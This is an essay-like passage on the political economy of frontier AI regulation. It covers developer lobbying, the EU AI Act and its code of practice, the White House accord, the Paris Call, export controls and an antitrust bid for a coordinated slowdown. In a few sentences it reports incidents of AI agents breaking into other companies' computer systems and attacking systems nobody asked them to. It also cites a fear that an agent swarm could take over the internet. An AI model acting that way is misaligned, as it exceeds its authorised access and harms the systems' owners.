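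Most of the large companies do want a single set of American rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported that the major companies preferred a federal standard to separate state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, they argue that 50 different regimes would slow development and help China. The Trump administration agrees, but in 2025 Congress dropped a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

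Developers can agree on who should make the rules and still disagree about what the rules should require. A national law could impose strict tests on every developer, or it could abolish the states' tests without replacing them. Even one company can take several positions. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pursuing laws state by state while its president was helping to fund the network that wanted to override those laws.

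Some executives have also changed their minds. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AI executives who had supported deregulation were calling the Trump administration's improvised controls worse than anything its predecessor had proposed. A company may prefer a demanding but predictable rule to case-by-case government decisions.

### A divided oligopoly

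Each of these companies can afford its own lobbying campaign, but because they are divided, some of their spending cancels out. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, sees this division as an opportunity for governments. In his account, a new industry's political power grows with its sales, so policymakers must learn what rules are needed before the industry becomes strong enough to block them. If the industry is "fractured politically", it has no united lobby to overwhelm the government. Companies also have a reason to reveal what they know about the technology, since each wants to win the argument against the others.

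Rivalry between developers may be a good check where one can expose another's weak safety claims. It is a poor check where they have a common interest, such as limiting their liability for harm. Companies that disagree on some questions can still act together on others, so a single judgement about the whole industry is misleading. The developers share an aim, as the theory requires, in choosing a national rulebook, but they mostly do not share one on its contents.

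Peltzman's model gives a further reason to doubt that governments will control prices or entry for the industry's benefit. In the earlier worked example, the politician gained almost nothing by regulating an oligopoly, because its price of 50 was already close to the politician's preferred price.

That conclusion depends on how hard the firms compete. If competition pushed the price down to 30, producers would earn 700 and consumers would have a surplus of 2,450. The politician's support would be 3,850, and raising the price to the politician's preferred 46.67 would add 417. A price war among developers would therefore make protection more attractive to them and to politicians.

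Peltzman's prediction is also about price and entry, whereas most proposed AI rules are about safety. It implies that governments are unlikely to run a cartel for frontier developers, but not that they will leave the industry unregulated.

### Barriers to entry, with and without laws

Frontier AI already has high barriers to entry. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* points out that training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips and proprietary data, and that a few firms increasingly control both. Large developers also benefit from economies of scale, and business customers complain that switching models is expensive. A licence would add little to these barriers, so incumbents have less reason to ask for one than truckers had.

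Competition from open-weight models gives frontier developers more reason to seek favorable rules. The best downloadable models come from China and are only a few months behind the leading American ones. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American developers are warning of AI's dangers just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. A safety rule that made it harder to publish or use open models would help the companies that sell access to closed ones.

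The coincidence is weak evidence of motive. In 2023, when open models were much less of a commercial threat, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. OpenAI also signed the letter against broad restrictions on open models, which a company would not do if its main aim were to ban them.

American lawmakers have tended to put the burden of frontier AI rules on large developers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered new models that cost at least $100 million to train.

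These thresholds reverse the effect of a fixed cost. If the $10 million rule in the earlier example applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the newcomer would pay nothing, and no covered company would pay more than 2 per cent of its revenue.

Stigler's work suggests why legislators might want such an exemption. American oil import quotas favoured small refineries because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption also removes a large group of potential opponents. The exemption counts against the idea that incumbents designed the law to keep newcomers out, but for these reasons it does not prove that legislators were thinking only of the public.

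The policy analyst Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that exemptions may not last. Because the frontier moves so fast, a threshold that catches only the largest models today will later catch models from much smaller firms, which may be unable to comply. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which now costs $100 million. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the same amount would cost about $17 million five years later. A revenue threshold avoids this particular problem.

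A regulator might also be able to lower the threshold. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that SB 1047 would have let a new state agency decide how much extra training brought a modified version of a large model under the law. The agency could have used this power to cover many small companies that adapt other people's models for schools or law firms.

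Even without licensing, incumbents could use technical standards to keep out rivals. Callander argues that the first companies in a market are the first to gain political power, and can lobby for standards that suit their technology. Later entrants may then copy the incumbents' approach to avoid becoming a target, leaving promising alternatives untried. He offers this as a theoretical possibility and gives no example from AI.

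The developers have a growing motive to seek protection from new entrants, but the New York law gives newcomers an advantage over them. Protection is more likely to come through gradual changes in the details, after most of the public has stopped following the subject.

### What businesses tell regulators

Technical knowledge helped the banks at Basel, and AI developers know more about their models than any government does. They might use this advantage to supply most of the evidence officials rely on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in written comments to American federal agencies.

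When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can comment. Tran and colleagues collected the comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from 10 agencies. They excluded mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 of 13,698. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of similar length from different kinds of organisation.

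Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

About half of the comments from businesses cited their own work, a rate not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citation, and only 10 of them were businesses. However, 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

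These results count against the idea that companies dominate public comments by flooding officials with research. They are much less informative about frontier developers in particular, because the business category included companies of every kind. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

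A count of citations also misses some of the most important information. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model may cite nothing but still tell the agency something nobody else knows. The researchers excluded reports attached to comments, and they could not tell whether the many websites that businesses cited were technical reports or promotional material.

The study's largest gap is that it does not measure influence. Many of the 40 proceedings had not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not check whose evidence the agencies used. They cite earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. Companies can also speak to officials in private meetings and testify before Congress. The developers probably do have an information advantage, but this study suggests they do not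 use it mainly through public comments.

### A public that is paying attention

Stigler's theory works best when the people who bear the cost of a rule do not notice it, but Americans have noticed AI. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area. In the November elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's report on the results.

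Anger over data centres also helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs had changed their tactics before the vote in response to opposition from voters in both parties.

Opposition to a data centre differs from demand for safer models, though. A data centre can raise electricity prices and use a lot of water in the area around it. The residents' losses are concentrated, and they can organise easily because they live near one another. Olson's theory would predict that they succeed, but it would not predict success for the far larger public at risk from a dangerous model.

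A local victory may also move the problem elsewhere. A company that cannot build in one county can look for another, or go abroad, and its models will reach the same customers. The votes are good evidence that politicians can now gain by opposing the AI industry, but politicians cannot learn from them which international rules to support.

### Other industries with lobbyists

The developers also face opponents who organised long ago. More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Only 30 per cent of them represented software and services companies. The rest represented health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries.

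Ball argues that some of the industries AI threatens could do more to capture an AI regulator than the developers could. His list of threatened groups includes schools and universities, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interests in American politics. Not all of these industries want to restrict AI, since many are its customers.

The 2024 essay in his newsletter gives a hypothetical example of how this might happen with schools. A state creates an agency to prevent AI catastrophes, but none occurs. The agency's staff have little to do and want to prove their value. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask politicians for help.

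The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents use. It reviews the developers' safety documents again and decides they are inadequate. It might demand a company's internal records or encourage a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give it more staff and wider powers. The agency becomes a little more hostile to AI at each step, even if nobody in the story is corrupt.

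In his 2025 paper, Ball adds that a regulator might require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. This resembles Stigler's example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. The rule would be presented as a safety measure, and it might make some patients or clients safer, but it would also protect the professionals' income.

The story is plausible but hypothetical. Ball gives more evidence that professions have resisted new technology than that they could take control of an agency created for another purpose. He also writes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Both arguments are reasons for caution about new regulators, so the choice between them matters mostly for predicting who would benefit if a government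 created one anyway.

Ball's interests have changed since he wrote these pieces. Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball* reports that his own biography now describes him as Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. His new role does not refute the argument, but his proposed alternative would suit developers. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse of AI.

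Ball wants several private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. A developer could still prefer the least demanding body, as American banks once did when they could choose among regulators.

Another objection, from a reader of the 2024 essay, is that if no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will still want to act and may pass something broader and worse. Wilson's account of how laws pass after a crisis makes this a serious possibility. The professions could influence a hurried law as freely as they could an established agency.

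International rules should weaken this threat somewhat. Teachers, doctors and lawyers usually organise within one country, and their licences seldom apply abroad. These professions would have more influence when a government puts an agreement into national law than when diplomats negotiate it. Media companies are an exception, because the largest publishers and record companies operate in many countries.

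The developers therefore do not match the last part of the profile, because their opponents include attentive voters and industries with their own lobbyists. Only the future victims of an AI disaster fit Stigler's picture of people with no one to speak for them.

### Belief, profit and control

The economic theory usually assumes that companies want profit. Some developers say AI could be extremely dangerous and ask governments to regulate it, which might mean they care about something other than profit. The R Street Institute considers many safety advocates sincere but warns that they may end up as Yandle's Baptists, with rent-seeking companies as the bootleggers.

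A developer may be both bootlegger and Baptist. One way to see the difficulty is to suppose that a company supports a rule if

ΔP + b × S > 0.

Here ΔP is the change in the company's profit, S is the value of the harm the rule would prevent, and b is the weight its leaders give to preventing that harm. If they care only about profit, b is zero.

Suppose a rule would prevent $2 billion in expected harm and cost the company $60 million. If b, the weight the company gives to preventing harm relative to its own profit, is zero, the company opposes the rule. If b is 0.05, it values the prevented harm at $100 million and supports the rule. If the rule would instead raise profit by $60 million, the company would support it at either value of b, so we could not infer its motives from its support.

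The informative cases are those where a developer's beliefs and profits conflict. Support for the RAISE Act may be one, because the Act puts duties on large developers and mostly exempts small ones. Public First, which Anthropic backs, spent heavily to elect a legislator who helped write it. That spending is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out newcomers.

There are other commercial explanations, however. A testing rule would cost less for a company that already tests its models carefully than for its rivals, and a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff. The link to Anthropic is also indirect. According to Stan's article on the companies' aims, by July 2026 Anthropic's contribution to the campaign was restricted to policy education, so other donors may have paid for the advertisements.

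Sincere belief does not guarantee good rules either. The company makes its own estimate of S, and may believe that its rivals are careless and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. It would then see a rule that slowed its competitors as a gain for safety, and would ask for much the same protection as a cynical company would.

Control of the company affects how far its leaders can act on their beliefs. Managers who answer to ordinary shareholders cannot give up much profit for long, but founders with enough votes can. Anthropic's seven co-founders kept a majority of the votes on most matters when the company went public in November 2026, so they could accept a costly safety rule that other shareholders opposed or reject a rule that those shareholders wanted.

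Founders who control their companies still have a profit motive. Much of a founder's wealth is usually in the company's shares, so a rule that cuts profits may cost the founder more than it costs a salaried manager. Some of the largest political donations also came from individuals such as Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, whose views may differ from those of some companies they have a stake in.

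The theory is less useful for predicting which rules leaders who act on conviction will support than which rules ordinary companies will support, but it may still help predict which rules will last. A rule that makes incumbents money will have defenders whoever is in charge, while one that depended on the convictions of a developer's leaders would lose its support if they changed their minds, sold their shares or lost control.

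## What developers have sought and obtained in AI rules that cross borders

Money and access matter only if they change the rules. Since 2022, frontier developers have asked for changes to several sets of rules that reach across borders, and their requests can often be compared with what governments adopted. Showing that the developers caused the result is much harder, because some governments wanted the same thing for their own reasons.

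### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use. Software that screened job applicants, for instance, would count as high-risk. The draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament proposed some after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Developers wanted most of the duties to fall on the businesses that use their models. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise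 the amount of computing power at which the strictest duties would begin.

France, Germany and Italy then took much the same side, proposing in November 2023 that the makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had Mistral AI to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies that hoped to catch up with their American rivals. Mistral also had good connections. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the company and advised it.

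The three governments did not get self-regulation. Under the Act, most developers of general-purpose models must document them, and all must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The developer of a model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must normally also test it for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

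As with Basel III, how much developers appear to have gained depends on the starting point. The EU's final AI Act was much stricter on general-purpose AI models than the Commission's first draft, but looser than the Parliament's 2023 text, which would have required the developer of any such model to reduce foreseeable risks. Lobbying may explain why the final Act was looser than the Parliament's text, but so may the French, German and Italian governments' wish to have AI companies of their own. The two explanations overlap, since Mistral was lobbying a French government that already wanted it to succeed.

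### The code of practice

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaigning groups could comment. The large developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the workshops gave them privileged access.

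Google and Meta criticised the drafts in public, particularly the parts on copyright and on testing by outsiders. The American government also pressed the Commission to change course. The experts published the final code in July 2025, more than two months late.

Birhane and colleagues say the code was weakened at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. The final version requires every signatory to address four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers have much more freedom to decide whether other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, matter for a particular model.

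Carpenter's suggestion of using a statute as the benchmark is useful here because the EU, unlike most bodies that make rules across borders, has an elected parliament. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so a code that makes such harm a lower priority departs somewhat from the law it is supposed to implement.

It is less clear that developers brought this about. They had pressed for a shorter, more flexible code, but at least as hard against outside testing, which survived. Signatories must let independent experts evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model closely resembles one already known to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. The drafters may also have doubted that anyone could measure a model's effect on rights as well as they could measure its ability to help with a cyberattack.

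About two dozen companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Most of the safety chapter would have been familiar to the developers that signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published their own policies for testing models and deciding when one was too dangerous to release. Complying with the code therefore cost them less than it would cost a company without such policies, although the code has simpler requirements for small firms. This overlap with existing policies is also a reason to doubt that complying cost the largest developers much, even where they failed to get the terms they wanted.

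### A delay for everyone else

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend important parts of the AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

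Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. Companies asked for a delay and got most of what they wanted, but officials had their own doubts. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report for the Commission that complicated digital rules were holding back European companies. President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

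The delay also did little for frontier developers directly. Their duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect, and the negotiators left those duties in place. The delay mainly helped manufacturers, banks, employers and the software companies that supply them. Developers may still gain indirectly, because a bank that faces fewer rules on AI is more likely to buy it.

The statute cannot serve as a benchmark here because the legislature itself changed the law. Proving capture would require showing that the delay harmed the public, not merely that it helped business. That would be difficult for the months when companies had no standards to follow, and easier for any time after the standards were ready.

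### Who writes the European standards

A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. A joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards, which gives it unusual power. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies, while only 9 per cent came from civil society. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft had people on the committee.

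Company employees take part in standards work much as shipping companies sit in national delegations at the International Maritime Organization. The work is slow, technical and usually unpaid, so most of the people who do it have employers who can spare them. A company's engineers may also be the only people who know whether a test will work.

Membership shows that companies had access, but not how they used it. Corporate members would have had a motive to work slowly, since late standards became a reason to postpone the law. But consensus committees are often late, and the companies that planned to comply needed the standards most. Finding capture here would require comparing successive drafts with companies' comments, as Lall did for a few provisions of Basel II.

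### The White House accord

In the United States, developers obtained a set of voluntary promises. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they accepted:

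1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

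The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' computer systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Wilson's theory would predict a tough law at such a moment. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called on Congress to act and described self-regulation by large technology companies as "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

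Policy may have moved towards what the industry wanted over the summer. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that in June the administration was proposing to vet AI models, and that some in the industry disliked the plan. If the accord was meant to replace vetting, the companies exchanged government vetting for promises they could keep in their own way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political group aligned with Trump.

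The donation is consistent with capture, but Trump did not need it to oppose regulation, since he had campaigned against Biden's AI rules before the Brockmans gave the money. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also wanted more than Trump offered and called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

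### The Paris Call

Six weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research or campaigning groups.

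The declaration stayed open to new signatories. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

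Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut down any model they control, even one still in training or used only inside the company. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Together, the signatories said they would develop a common way to evaluate models and publish results that were not sensitive.

Developers promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites outside testers therefore doesn't have to change anything, and one that does not could argue that testing is inconsistent with its existing practice. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. They agreed to explore whether a system for sharing reports of serious incidents would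 help.

The wording on verification is unsettled. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", and so does the version published by the Dutch government. The Canadian version leaves out verification.

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Nine by 10 November, without the United States or China |
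| Large AI companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Outside evaluation | An independent auditor or evaluator should check the company's controls | Developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Oversight within the company | An independent committee of the board | A clear structure with "independent oversight" |
| Further work | Companies meet to set standards | Governments, researchers and companies develop a common framework |
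| Legal force | None | None |

The loose wording suits developers, but nobody has published the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for it. Not every developer wanted loose rules. Two months earlier, Amodei had called on governments to make every frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Governments had their own reasons to keep the text loose. It is easier to collect signatures for a vague promise, and France could not bind American companies whose government stayed out.

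The declaration also contains little that would keep newcomers out. The signatories acknowledge the danger that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but want to preserve the benefits of such models. The signatories included Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download.

The signatories of the Paris Call listed the earlier efforts they were building on, including a G7 meeting and promises that companies had made at a summit in Seoul, but they did not mention the White House accord. For Google and Meta, which signed the accord but not the Call, the accord looks more like a substitute for the Call than a model for it. They may have been following their government's lead, or they may have preferred to make promises only to a government that had told them to police themselves.

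The accord could still influence other countries without any treaty. Its six signatories sell around the world, and foreign governments may find it convenient to adopt any common standard their meetings produce. Banks achieved something similar at Basel when they persuaded regulators to use models the banks had already built.

### Talks at the United Nations

Progress has been slower where every government has a seat. When the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in 2025, it asked for reports that were relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026. Around the same time, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety, and developing countries asked for more say in how AI develops, The Straits Times reported.

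In a framework convention, states agree on general aims and leave binding limits to later agreements. To protect the ozone layer, governments signed a convention with few obligations in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later, once the science was clearer and DuPont had gone from opposing limits to supporting them. This approach makes a first agreement easier to reach, but states may never agree on the limits.

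Some developers once asked for more than this. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and another colleague at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most advanced AI projects. No government has created such a body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

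This refusal would probably have stopped a strong agreement even if developers had never lobbied, because American companies lead the industry and a limit that did not apply to them would achieve little. Developers may have helped to form the government's view, but its dislike of international control extends well beyond AI.

### Keeping Chinese models out

OpenAI made its clearest request for a barrier to competitors in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan. The Biden administration had recently sorted countries into three tiers and given the top tier the easiest access to American AI chips. OpenAI proposed that top-tier countries ban Chinese AI equipment, as well as Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks such as the theft of intellectual property. It described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by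 the state.

Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. A ban in many countries would have been the kind of entry control Stigler described, except that foreign governments would have imposed it to the benefit of an American company. OpenAI also had a real security argument, because Chinese law can oblige companies to give the state their data. But this argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can run them on their own computers without sending data to China.

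OpenAI did not get the ban it sought. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the tier system, before most of the rules took effect. The administration's AI plan, published in July, emphasised selling American technology abroad and encouraging American open models. Some governments had restricted DeepSeek, but they started before OpenAI made its proposal. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy in January, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. By July 2026 OpenAI had signed the letter against broad restrictions on open models.

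Barriers to entry, such as a ban of this kind, are also harder to obtain from several states than from one, because most countries have no frontier developer to protect and their businesses like cheap models. Any government that refused to join the ban would have given its own companies an advantage.

Anthropic has put more effort into controls on chips than on models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive lists export controls among the policies the company had supported so far, along with laws on transparency and the collection of data on jobs. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, but the American government introduced them in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, and gave military reasons. The government has also loosened them in some respects. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before,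 which Nvidia wanted and Anthropic did not.

### Permission to slow down together

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing the development of frontier AI, a request that would worry students of cartels. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to improve much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

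He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit permanent outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

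An agreement between developers to slow down would raise an antitrust problem, because competitors would be agreeing to compete less. Such a slowdown could appeal even to companies that cared nothing about safety. Suppose two developers each take in $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion of it on better models, leaving a profit of $10 billion each. If both cut this spending to $12 billion and keep their customers, each makes $18 billion. But if only one cuts, it loses $12 billion of business to the other. Its profit falls to $6 billion, and its competitor's rises to $22 billion.

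Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. A binding agreement not to race would raise their combined profit from $20 billion to $36 billion, even if it made nobody safer. Customers would wait longer for better models. The same agreement would also solve the problem for two companies that sincerely wanted to be careful but feared losing business. Companies with either motive would request it, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

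As Olson explained, a cartel usually needs every firm to join. A developer outside the agreement could take customers from those inside it, which gives members a reason to want Chinese developers included or held back. Amodei proposes both, with talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That assurance may be a practical way to get companies to agree, but cartels also offer it to their members.

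Altman and Musk responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that Anthropic was winning that race, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobbied for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

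Companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors away, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A few senators were more receptive, and had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

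The request also led four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, accusing them of having already agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers relied on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers argue that a slowdown could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their case may be hard to prove, because public statements of support are not an agreement.

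In November, Amodei asked for binding laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, permanent outside evaluators, limits on unrestrained AI self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A law would remove much of the antitrust problem, because the government would set and enforce the limit. It would still matter who supplied the details. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Haselmann and colleagues found that bank regulators who had once worked for a large bank supported its position most.

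### What studies of capture in AI have measured

Wei and colleagues asked experts how industry influences American AI policy. The most common answer, given in 15 of 17 interviews, was that companies shape which questions policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the management of information in nine. Officials' deference to prestigious companies and influence through the media each came up in seven.

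These are informed impressions, and Wei and colleagues did not try to measure whether any policy had changed. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the companies' side is missing. They also showed the experts a list of ways to exert influence before asking which ones mattered, and this may have affected the answers. Four of the interviews were with Europeans, and none were with people from Asia, Africa or Latin America.

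The study by Birhane and colleagues is larger and more critical of the industry. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and tested the list on 25 articles. They then read 75 Reuters news stories and marked every mechanism they found. The 100 articles contained 249 instances. The most common mechanisms were trying to influence public debate and knowledge, and avoiding laws on matters such as copyright, privacy and competition or interpreting them in disputed ways. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it.

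The study is most useful as a list of possible cases of capture to investigate. Its count does not mean that capture happened 249 times, and Birhane and colleagues write that they did not seek to measure how much capture occurs. Journalists report conflict more readily than uneventful meetings. A company that argues that its use of copyrighted books is legal may turn out to be right. Some of the examples are choices by governments, such as a decision to stop enforcing a rule. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these count as capture only if the industry brought them about.

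In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued on more theoretical grounds that rules on new technologies are prone to capture, that powerful organisations can use them to enrich themselves, and that AI safety rules have no special protection against this. He examined possible remedies and concluded that much more work was needed before anyone could be confident that regulating AI for safety would do more good than harm.

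Metcalf's argument is a good reason to check whether any proposal would favor incumbents, but a weaker reason to prefer no rules. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak rules or none, and the record since then supports their view more than Metcalf's.

### Protection or avoidance

Developers have asked for protective regulation but have seldom obtained it. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, which is close to what Stigler would have expected from an incumbent. Congress created no such agency. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. A proposed ban on Chinese models also failed, and the administration rejected an antitrust exemption.

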